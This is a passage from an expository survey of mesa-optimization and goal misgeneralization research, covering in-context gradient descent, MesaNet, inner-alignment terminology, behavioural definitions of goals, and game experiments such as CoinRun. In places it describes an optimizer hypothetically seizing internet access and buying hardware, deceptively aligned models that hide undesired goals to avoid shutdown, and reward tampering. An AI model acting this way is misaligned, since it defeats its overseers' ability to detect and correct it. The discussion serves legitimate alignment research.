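Skalse had anticipated this objection and asked his readers to compare two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and tries to stop people from turning it off while it works. Both are physical objects that affect their surroundings, but they are clearly different. Power doesn't explain the difference, since the first computer might be better at solving linear programs.

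A commenter explained that side effects, such as the heat any computer gives off, don't make a solver a steering system, because a steering system has to bring about a particular state of its surroundings systematically. If all of a solver's feedback comes from inside the computer, only states inside the computer improve its score. The commenter also described how an optimizer could still come to act on the outside world. It might search for a program that will produce its answer as quickly as possible, and the fastest might be one that sends radio signals using the computer's circuits, gets onto the internet and buys better hardware. If the optimizer could predict this, it would choose that program and would then be changing the world to solve its original problem sooner.

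That scenario requires a search over programs and a way to foresee their physical effects. The commenter noted that scoring programs with a fixed formula for running time, instead of their actual speed, would remove this problem. Skalse answered that much depends on the design, because a highly intelligent system may contain a search algorithm that has no access to what the whole system knows about the world. He wanted people to examine each case instead of assuming the result, and he didn't claim that solvers never turn into systems that steer the world.

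Shah suggested that the important difference is whether an optimizer has knowledge about its environment. His example was a very powerful solver for logical formulas. If someone encoded how the world works in a formula and asked for actions that would achieve a goal, the solver would look like a steering system. A reader asked about a solver that finds such plans but doesn't carry them out. Shah thought it was more like an ordinary solver, and that one acting in the world would be both a solver and a steering system. Another commenter doubted that knowledge was necessary, because training might happen to find an effective way to influence the environment. The tabular agent supports this doubt, since it reaches the exit without a map.

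### In-context learning

Later work on in-context learning gave researchers a trained solver whose internals they could study. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples while the weights stay fixed, as GPT-3 did. In an example from Zewe, a language model sees several sentences labeled positive or negative and then labels a new one correctly. Some researchers proposed that the network runs its own learning algorithm as it reads, much as Demski had suggested for the slot-machine agents.

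Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains N examples, each a number xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, and the task is to find a multiplier w so that w times x gives y. The usual measure of error is the least-squares loss:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

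One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

If w starts at zero, it becomes (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ after one step. The prediction for a new input x_new is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx_new)

An attention layer can calculate this. It gives each example the score xᵢx_new, then uses the scores to weight and add the answers yᵢ. Linear attention, a simplified version, uses the raw scores instead of converting them into proportions, so it can match the formula exactly. The same construction works when x and y are lists of numbers and w is a matrix.

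For example, suppose the hidden rule is "double it", the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.3. The layer computes

ŷ = (0.3/2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 4.5

The correct answer is 6. Gradient descent gives the same 4.5, because one step moves w from 0 to 1.5. A second layer can take another step by applying the same formula to what is left of each answer. The first step accounted for 1.5 of the first answer and 3 of the second, which leaves 0.5 and 1, so the second step adds 1.125 to the prediction.

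| Steps | Implied w | Prediction for x = 3 | Loss on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 5.625 | 0.02 |

The layer changes the answers it is working on, and the result is the same as if it had adjusted a small model and then used it. The layer never stores w or calculates the loss.

### The 2022 and 2023 experiments

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on random problems, each with its own hidden linear rule. For each problem, the network received ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one answer, and had to predict the answer for a new input. No problem repeated, so the network couldn't memorize the rules.

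The researchers compared a trained layer with a control layer whose weights they set by hand to perform one step of gradient descent. They tuned the control's step size on 10,000 problems and tested both layers on 10,000 more. The two layers had the same error and made almost identical predictions. Both also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training. After correcting for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the hand-set ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets performed equally well. The match between the weights is much stronger evidence than similar behavior alone.

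Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched well with a modified version of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs so that the error falls faster. The match was weaker with standard attention. A single standard layer couldn't equal one gradient step, but it came closer with two heads (attention units that work in parallel).

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", citing the 2019 paper. They suggested that language models learn from examples by similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

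These networks had been trained on exactly the skill that the experiments then tested. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed this limitation by training networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest version, each item was a list of numbers calculated from the previous item using a hidden linear rule, with some noise added. Every sequence had a new rule, so the network had to infer it from the earlier items.

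They proposed that the network fits a linear model Φ to the sequence by reducing

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖²

where s_k is the kth item and the sum runs over the pairs of neighboring items up to the current item, s_t. They called this the mesa-objective. It measures how badly Φ would have predicted each item from the one before it. The network then applies Φ to the latest item to predict the next.

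One-layer networks with linear attention learned a single gradient step almost exactly. The researchers could describe a six-layer network with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as optimization, so they trained probes on the network's activations. The probes' predictions of the next item improved from layer to layer, as expected if the network was gradually fitting a model. In standard transformers with seven attention layers, the prediction error fell with the length of the sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer. The evidence from probes and error curves for the deeper networks is less direct than the matching weights in the one-layer networks.

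The same paper reports a small failure that bears on Hubinger's reply. The researchers gave the trained networks a new kind of input, in which questions and answers alternated (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). The networks learned from these examples less well than they could have, because their first layer had learned to pair every item with the next. With n examples, they therefore fitted a model to the n useful pairs, such as (x₁, y₁), and also to n − 1 meaningless ones, such as (y₁, x₂). Adding a specially trained marker after each example improved the results considerably.

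This resembles pseudo-alignment, because fitting all neighboring pairs was the right objective in training and the networks kept doing it when half the pairs no longer mattered. It supports Hubinger's claim that a solver can keep the wrong objective in a new situation, although here the only consequence was a less accurate estimate.

### Later proofs and objections

Two papers from 2023 have since proved parts of this account. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* shows that for one layer of linear attention trained on linear regression, the weights that minimize the loss carry out one step of gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* extends the analysis to steps that also adjust for how the inputs vary.

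Proving that certain weights are best doesn't prove that training will find them. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied what training finds in a one-layer linear network that predicts the next item in a sequence. They proved that training leads to the one-step algorithm if the data meet a certain condition, then studied the algorithm's limits under the same condition. These proofs cover networks far simpler than any language model.

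Whether real language models learn this way is much less certain. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the earlier work supported only the claim that some transformer weights can imitate gradient descent on a given task, not the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights.

Their objections concern both the weights and the behavior of real models. In the 2022 construction, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in two of the weight matrices would be zero for a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a language model released by Meta. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, which can't be built into fixed weights in advance, and the division is undefined when there are no examples. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to learn from examples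 hardly changed over a stretch of training in which the weights changed steadily, so that ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also ignores their order, because it adds up the errors. In the doubling example, swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) still gives 4.5. Language models are known to be highly sensitive to the order of examples. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning and gradient descent on LLaMA-7B, using eight examples in ten different orders, and found that the two differed in their sensitivity to order. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

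The order argument is strong evidence against language models running this particular algorithm, but it doesn't rule out other learning algorithms that process examples one at a time. The 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues partly answers the complaint about training, since its networks learned only to predict the next item, but they were trained on artificial lists of numbers, not text.

A rival description is that the network infers which task the examples probably come from and answers accordingly. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents this Bayesian account alongside the one based on gradient descent. The two accounts can agree, and von Oswald and colleagues noted that the algorithm they found is also a correct form of Bayesian inference for their artificial sequences. The choice between them matters for the 2019 definition because a network might recognize a familiar task from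 a few examples without optimizing anything.

### MesaNet

If networks solve least-squares problems slowly, over many layers, a layer that solves them completely should improve performance. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a "mesa-layer" in 2023, and a two-layer network with one did better on their artificial sequences than any other model they tried. In the doubling example, an exact solution gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6 in one step.

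The original layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that runs in parallel and used it in language models with up to a billion parameters. The layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an answer step by step, to find the linear model that best fits everything read so far. It takes 30 steps by default, but stopping once the answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine with no loss of performance.

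The researchers compared MesaNet with a transformer and with several recurrent networks, which use a fixed amount of memory however long the text is. All had the same basic design and were trained on the same 50 billion tokens. MesaNet predicted text better than the other purely recurrent networks and about as well as the transformer on average, doing better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. At a billion parameters, it scored 41.8 percent on tasks that required recalling information from the input, compared with 52.3 percent for the transformer and 40.5 percent for the next best recurrent network. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to solve these problems while it runs.

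Despite its name, MesaNet isn't a clear case of mesa-optimization, because its designers wrote the solver themselves, just as TreeQN's designers built in a tree search. MesaNet's designers noted that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". Training determines which numbers each attention head predicts and what it uses to predict them.

MesaNet also has no single mesa-objective. Each head in each layer solves its own least-squares problem anew for every token, and the researchers found that these problems differ widely between heads. Someone trying to compare the mesa-objective with the base objective would find many small objectives, none of which describes what the whole network is for.

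### An objective that concerns only a prediction

The one-layer networks of 2022 and 2023 are the best documented of these cases, and they arguably meet the 2019 definition as written. Training produced the optimization algorithm inside the network, its options are linear models, and its objective is the least-squares loss. Hubinger and colleagues counted gradient descent as search, and each layer follows the slope of a loss that researchers can write down. A strict reader could still object that one gradient step doesn't compare candidates, or that a layer that never calculates its loss doesn't represent it explicitly.

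The loss depends only on how well a model fits numbers that are already in the input. The network can't reduce it by changing those numbers, acquiring resources or influencing its developers, because it searches only over linear models. Since it doesn't choose among actions of its own, it isn't an agent in Hubinger's sense. If someone used its predictions to control a robot, the robot would have better forecasts, but the robot's goals would have to come from another part of the system.

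The 2019 paper left open whether search is sufficient for the kind of objective that worried its authors. In-context gradient descent suggests that search is not sufficient. It does support their expectation that training can produce an optimizer nobody designed, and it shows that training can do so easily when a single step of the inner optimization already helps. But this solver's objective covers only the next prediction, so a report of "mesa-optimization" in this sense gives little reason to expect a system that steers the world.

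## Definitions by behavior

The 2019 definition arguably covers in-context gradient descent, which doesn't steer anything, and excludes Barnett's red-seeking lander, which flies skillfully to the wrong place. Some researchers prefer to define the problem by what a system does in new situations, whatever computation produces the behavior. They then have to explain, without pointing to a goal inside the system, what it means for the system to pursue one.

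### Hubinger's terms of 2020

By 2020, some people used "inner alignment" to mean agreement between a mesa-objective and the base objective. Others used it more broadly, to mean that any system's objective carries over to new situations along with its capabilities. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) kept the term for the narrow sense and called the broad one "objective robustness".

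Most of his definitions use the behavioral objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behavior. They are based on what the best policy for that objective would do, to set aside the system's mistakes.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent does nothing that people would judge bad or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The best policy for its behavioral objective would be impact aligned |
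| Capability robustness | The agent does well on its behavioral objective even in unfamiliar situations |
| Objective robustness | The best policy for its behavioral objective would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective |
| Inner alignment | The best policy for its mesa-objective would be acceptable by that same standard |
| Outer alignment | Any model that performed perfectly on the training objective, given unlimited data, would be intent aligned |

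Hubinger linked the terms by implication:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The first arrow depends on the assumption that a mesa-optimizer's behavior reveals its mesa-objective. It doesn't hold in reverse, because a maze agent that learned the rule "walk to the nearest door" could be objective robust without having a mesa-objective. Hubinger placed deceptive alignment under inner alignment only on the assumption that deception requires mesa-optimization. Without that assumption, he wrote, deceptive alignment becomes a problem of objective robustness.

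One reviewer of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* found it far from clear what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's objective is fine but the result is a catastrophe, so the last arrow implies that the researcher lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer couldn't see in what sense.

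Demski's *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* objects that a behavioral objective depends on what a system brings about, which makes it a strange basis for defining intent. He proposes defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead. Outer and inner alignment would then add up to intent alignment directly, as beginners tend to expect, but only for systems that have a mesa-objective. A commenter replies that if intentional behavior requires a mesa-objective, humans can't act intentionally, and asks for a notion of intent that also covers messier, partly competing internal goals.

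### Objectives or generalization

In June 2021, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco compared two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. The objective-focused approach, which they found in the 2019 paper and in Hubinger's terminology, concerns what objective a trained system pursues and how to make that objective match the base objective. The generalization-focused approach, which they took from Shah's talks and comments, concerns how the system will behave outside training. In this second approach, outer alignment means getting the desired behavior on the training distribution, and the remaining problem is to ensure that the system does not behave catastrophically on any input.

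The two approaches differ in what they require of the base objective. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment requires the base objective to give suitable scores in every situation a model might meet. Koch and Langosco pointed out that scores for situations outside training have no influence on the model that training produces. For example, if every door in training is red, the maze agent will be the same whether or not its reward function would score a blue door correctly.

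The objective-focused approach requires a system to have an objective definite enough to compare with another. For a mesa-optimizer, this is the mesa-objective. For any other system, it is the behavioral objective, which Koch and Langosco found hard to pin down. If someone infers it from behavior in every possible situation and treats everything the system does as intended, the result is the trivial objective of doing whatever the system does. The system can never do badly on this objective, so capability robustness is automatic. Allowing for mistakes requires a rule for telling a mistake from an unusual preference, and it is unclear what that rule would be. If the objective is inferred from a limited number of observations, many objectives will fit them.

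The generalization-focused approach can state the problem without mentioning objectives, but it needs a standard for acceptable behavior in situations nobody has seen yet. Koch and Langosco still wanted to separate systems that break down from systems that competently do the wrong thing. They accepted that these failures lie on a spectrum, with no clear boundary unless someone understands how the system's goals work internally. One commenter thought every failure of robustness could be described as a failure of the objective. Another asked how the approach would classify a model that hacked the computer it was training on, since the catastrophe would happen during training rather than after it.

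### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made the broad problem testable in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it still acts capably in a new environment but appears to optimize a different reward, and so earns little of the original one. If it instead gets stuck or acts at random, its capabilities have failed to generalize.

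To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compared two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through its environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

For each reward function R on a list, the first line multiplies the probability that an agent pursuing R would follow this path by η(R), the plausibility of R before anyone saw the path, and then sums the results. The second line does the same for devices, which are rules that map observations to actions without pursuing a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the test is low and the agent explanation gives the observed paths a higher probability, on average, than the device explanation.

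The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. They scripted the paths instead of taking them from trained networks. When a path led straight to the goal's former location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent. When a path wandered at random until it happened to join a memorized route, the probability was 0.0674. The method distinguished the two failures, but the devices on the list received as input only the type of square in front of them, so the rival explanations did not include a table of moves for every position. Langosco and colleagues conceded that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

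*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind, defines the term for any learning system. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there. The model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in the test setting, but its behavior there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

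The capability condition makes the DeepMind definition stricter than Langosco and colleagues' in one respect. Suppose a network trained to collect coins never learned to recognize them and instead ran to where coins usually are. This could be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but it would be a capability failure under the DeepMind definition unless a little tuning would teach the network to find coins.

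Neither definition mentions search, so both fall at the middle of the three levels Shah had distinguished in his discussion with Mikulik. They are also more neutral than Barnett's "malign generalization", because they don't require the result to be worse than complete failure.

### The coin and the keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games and then changed one feature of the game. The agents were feedforward networks, and the researchers generally trained each one on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps.

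| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward at a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89 percent of the time |
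| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually missed the coin, though slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it mostly picked up coins by accident. An agent they trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

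In the maze with a line, the agent's preference for the gem is a mistake only if its developers wanted it to seek lines, because the training reward fit both yellow things and lines as the target. The result shows that the network tended to generalize by color rather than by shape, which nobody could have worked out from the reward.

The keys-and-chests game comes from Barnett's proposal. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it got distracted by the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those.

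A follow-up experiment on CoinRun shows how hard it is to tell which goal an agent has learned. The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates did not discernibly differ with and without a coin in view, and they were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, it would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

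The critic's estimate is the closest thing in this system to an explicit score, and it wrongly predicted what the agent would do. The critic helps train the actor, but the actor doesn't use the estimate to choose moves, so the estimate isn't a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense.

None of these results depends on finding a search inside the network. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Koch and Langosco had chosen the name "objective robustness" partly so that readers would not mistake the experiments for the first demonstration of mesa-optimization.

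### From grid games to a language model

The examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* cover a wider range of systems. In one, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained it in 25-step episodes, where monsters are almost always around, and tested it for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes didn't have this problem, having experienced what happens after the monsters are gone.

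Another agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know. During training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its own negative rewards the whole time, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. This case is more informative than most because nobody had designed the agent to show the failure.

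The researchers also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example contained two unknown values, which the model had to request. Gopher then requested the right values for expressions with one or three unknowns, but for 6 + 2 it output "What's 6?" before answering. The task involved no reinforcement learning, and the model's behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question.

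Many of the paper's examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The experiments are also several years old and mostly used small networks in simple games. They show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in current systems.

Later work has tried to prevent the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go to the coin after it continued learning in the test levels without reward information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests, with Barnett's original numbers, and defines a proxy goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In most levels with three keys and ten chests, an agent pursuing the proxy collects keys somewhat too early but still opens chests, so these levels barely distinguish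 the two goals. In most levels with ten keys and three chests, the agent takes long detours that delay opening the chests.

The regret of a policy on a level is the best possible score minus the score the policy gets. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

min_π max_level [best score(level) − score(π, level)]

Suppose a key-collecting agent loses 0.1 points on an ordinary level and 2 points on a level with many keys, and only one level in a hundred has many keys. Its average loss is about 0.12 points, which might have little effect on training. Its largest loss is 2 points, so a method that looks for the worst level would give training a much larger error to correct. This works only if the possible levels include some where the agent's goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior, but it doesn't require knowing whether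 the agent searches.

### Systems that return to a target

In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system by its behavior. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, which he called the basin of attraction, and it continues to do so even when disturbed along the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, each step replaces x with

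x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, x becomes 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and then 1.41. If someone overwrites it with 0.5 while the program is running, it goes to 0.68, 0.88, 1.10 and 1.27 and continues toward the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a variable like this. Flint noted that every basin of attraction has limits. In this program, a value of −1 would lead to the negative root, and a value of 10 would make the steps grow without end.

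Flint's definition applies to whole physical systems and doesn't require a separate optimizer within them. A team of builders with a plan and materials is an optimizing system, because if someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders will put them back. A growing tree is also one, although no part of it optimizes the rest. Billiard balls on a table are not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. A bottle cap doesn't put back spilled water, so Flint's definition excludes it, as the 2019 definition does.

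A thermostat and its room would meet Flint's definition, as would a guided missile and its target, provided the missile can correct for the target's turns. The definition therefore includes the steering systems that the 2019 definition leaves out. It also accommodates the ease of redirecting a system, which Flint called retargetability and Wentworth made central to his account of search. A robot is retargetable because changing a few memory cells can give it a new destination, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

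The ball in the valley is an optimizing system under this definition, though a weak one. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. *Defining optimization* accepts that such simple systems are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class. Other readers thought the definition was too broad. One pointed out that a metal bar with hot and cold ends moves toward an even temperature from almost any starting point.

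It may also exclude too much. One commenter described a program that finds the lowest point of a function by solving an equation in one pass, so it has no intermediate answer to disturb and correct. This program resembles the algebraic solver that was a problem for definitions of search. Another commenter imagined an agent that wants to travel as fast as possible, which has no set of target states because it would always prefer to go faster. The commenter suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, but that would bring back the question of where the utility function comes from.

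### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behavior. They based it on Dennett's intentional stance.

The calculation starts with a utility function U that the system might be pursuing. For each level of success at U, it constructs a policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies serve as predictions of how a more or less competent agent pursuing U would act. The goal-directedness of the actual policy π is then

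MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the constructed policies, D over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. The formula takes the best of the predictions and measures how much better it does than assuming that the system picks at random. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" also gives an 80 percent chance of moving toward it, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing averages ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because avoiding it every time is just as unlikely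 to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The task limits how high the score can go, so easy goals give little evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score for the original objective fell, because more policies would have done well anyway.

If the utility function to test is unknown, the method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class has to be limited, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the trivial objective of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over things other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

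A maze planner and a lookup table of its answers get the same score because the formula uses only the policy. This is an advantage for predicting which exit a system will reach, but a disadvantage for predicting what it would do if an exit moved to a place the table doesn't cover.

### Many goals for the same behavior

People who prefer structural definitions reply that behavior on tested inputs fits many goals and can't show which of them will govern behavior on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a small numerical example. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user named Alice. It scores each flight on cost, stops and night travel, and books the one with the highest score. Alice's weights for these features are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant might learn 1, −5 and 2.

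| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 3, nonstop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New: cost 9, nonstop, night | −12 | 11 |

The two new flights are not from the paper. Both sets of weights favor the first of the three past flights, which is the one Alice chose. When both options are nonstop, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight. The past choices couldn't have revealed this difference, but anyone who looked at the three learned weights would have seen that the assistant prefers high prices. A large network doesn't store its preferences as three labeled numbers, so inspecting it this way would be far harder.

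Testing an agent in more environments can narrow the set of objectives that fit its behavior. A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* suggested defining the mesa-objective as whatever objective fits the agent's behavior in every possible environment, and a behavioral objective as one that fits its behavior in the environments someone has tried. The commenter cited a proof that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of states and actions and an agent that always acts optimally. Another participant objected that no real agent can be cleanly separated from its environment and placed in a different one. The first commenter agreed that such an experimenter is rarely realistic but thought the idea could still help define the mesa-objective. In practice, developers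 can't try every environment before deployment.

Langosco and colleagues address this problem by assigning prior probabilities to possible rewards, which rules out the trivial objective as long as it isn't among those rewards. They also designed a new test for a case where two goals fit the same behavior. When an agent ran to the end of a level, its goal could have been "go right" or "go to the wall", so they used a permeable wall to distinguish the two. Other goals remained possible, and each would need its own test.

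Shah and colleagues accept that a system may have no single goal. They treat a goal as relative to a setting, and several goals can be consistent with a model's behavior there. They exclude trivial goals by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. They also say that their approach doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one, only that both are possible. Despite the objection, the definition can still describe failures after they happen, though it was never meant to predict them.

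Flint's definition avoids the trivial objective by requiring the target states to be few compared with the starting states. However, this comparison depends on how an observer describes the system. One reader noted that adding meaningless variables that always reset to zero would make the basin arbitrarily large without enlarging the target. The definition also does not specify what happens outside the basin, where an unfamiliar situation may put the system.

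MacDermott and colleagues limit the variables they consider, but they admit that this could miss a goal nobody thought to measure. Their score also depends on which situations a system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that mechanistic methods could have advantages on both points, since reverse engineering a network might reveal which variables its goals involve. In 2024 they considered that research to be in its infancy and behavioral methods more tractable.

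Deception is the hardest case for a behavioral definition. Shah and colleagues compare a model that does what its designers intended with one that has an undesired goal but behaves well because it knows that developers might shut it down. Because the two behave identically throughout training, both are consistent with the intended goal under the paper's definition, even though the second is described as pursuing a different one. Shah and colleagues recommend interpretability because a network that knows its actions are unwanted may contain traces of that knowledge. The definition doesn't require an internal goal, but detecting this kind of failure before it happens probably requires looking inside the model.

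*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more ordinary reason to care about an agent's internals. An agent might plan with a learned model of what its actions will do and a learned model of reward. Better predictions will help if it fails because its predictions are poor, but they may make things worse if it fails because its reward model is biased, since it will plan more competently toward the wrong goal. The paper therefore uses a category between the two camps, "internally-represented goals". This includes explicit reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role, so it doesn't require the agent to plan.

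### What the terms mean now

Both the broad and narrow senses of "inner alignment" are still in use. Hubinger reserved the term for mesa-optimizers, but *Goal Misgeneralization* uses "inner misalignment" for any difference between the training objective and the objective that best describes the resulting behavior. A Gopher model that outputs the question "What's 6?" is inner misaligned in the broad sense, but would be in Hubinger's sense only if someone found a search inside it. One participant in the debate over terms suspected it was too late to keep the narrow definition because they had seen prominent people use the broad one.

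Writers also disagree about how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization one type of goal misgeneralization, with a search algorithm and an explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, since a mesa-optimizer may have the right objective and an agent may pursue the wrong goal without searching. They add that a mesa-optimizer could pursue the right objective by unwanted means, or could deceive its developers during training, when goal misgeneralization by definition can't occur. They allow that a misaligned mesa-optimizer and a case of goal misgeneralization might be the same thing under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

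Definitions still vary in recent papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides the danger from reward maximization into goal misspecification, which it also calls an "outer alignment" failure, and goal misgeneralization, which it illustrates with the CoinRun agent. It also suggests that reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with its own reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. This use of the term is much broader than cases like CoinRun, where the agent runs past the coin.

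*The Veto Variable* (2026) is closer to the narrow usage. It describes goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as separate routes to a harmful goal. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In mesa-optimization, which the paper calls the inner-alignment route, training produces an optimizer whose objective differs from the training objective and which may conceal the difference. The 2019 definition doesn't require this difference, since it allows for robustly aligned mesa-optimizers.

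Research on in-context learning uses "mesa-optimizer" in another sense, for networks that only fit small models to the data in their input. In a paper from 2025 or 2026, the term may therefore refer to a learned solver of this kind, a learned search with an explicit objective, or a system with a misaligned objective.

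## What has been found inside trained networks

Since 2019, researchers have examined a few trained networks closely enough to check them against the definition. To confirm that a network fits, they would have to find several options represented inside it, an evaluation of those options, the objective used to evaluate them, and an output that depends on the result. The most detailed evidence comes from a small network that plays a puzzle game.

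### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. A good move often depends on pushes that come much later, which makes the game a common test of planning. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area.

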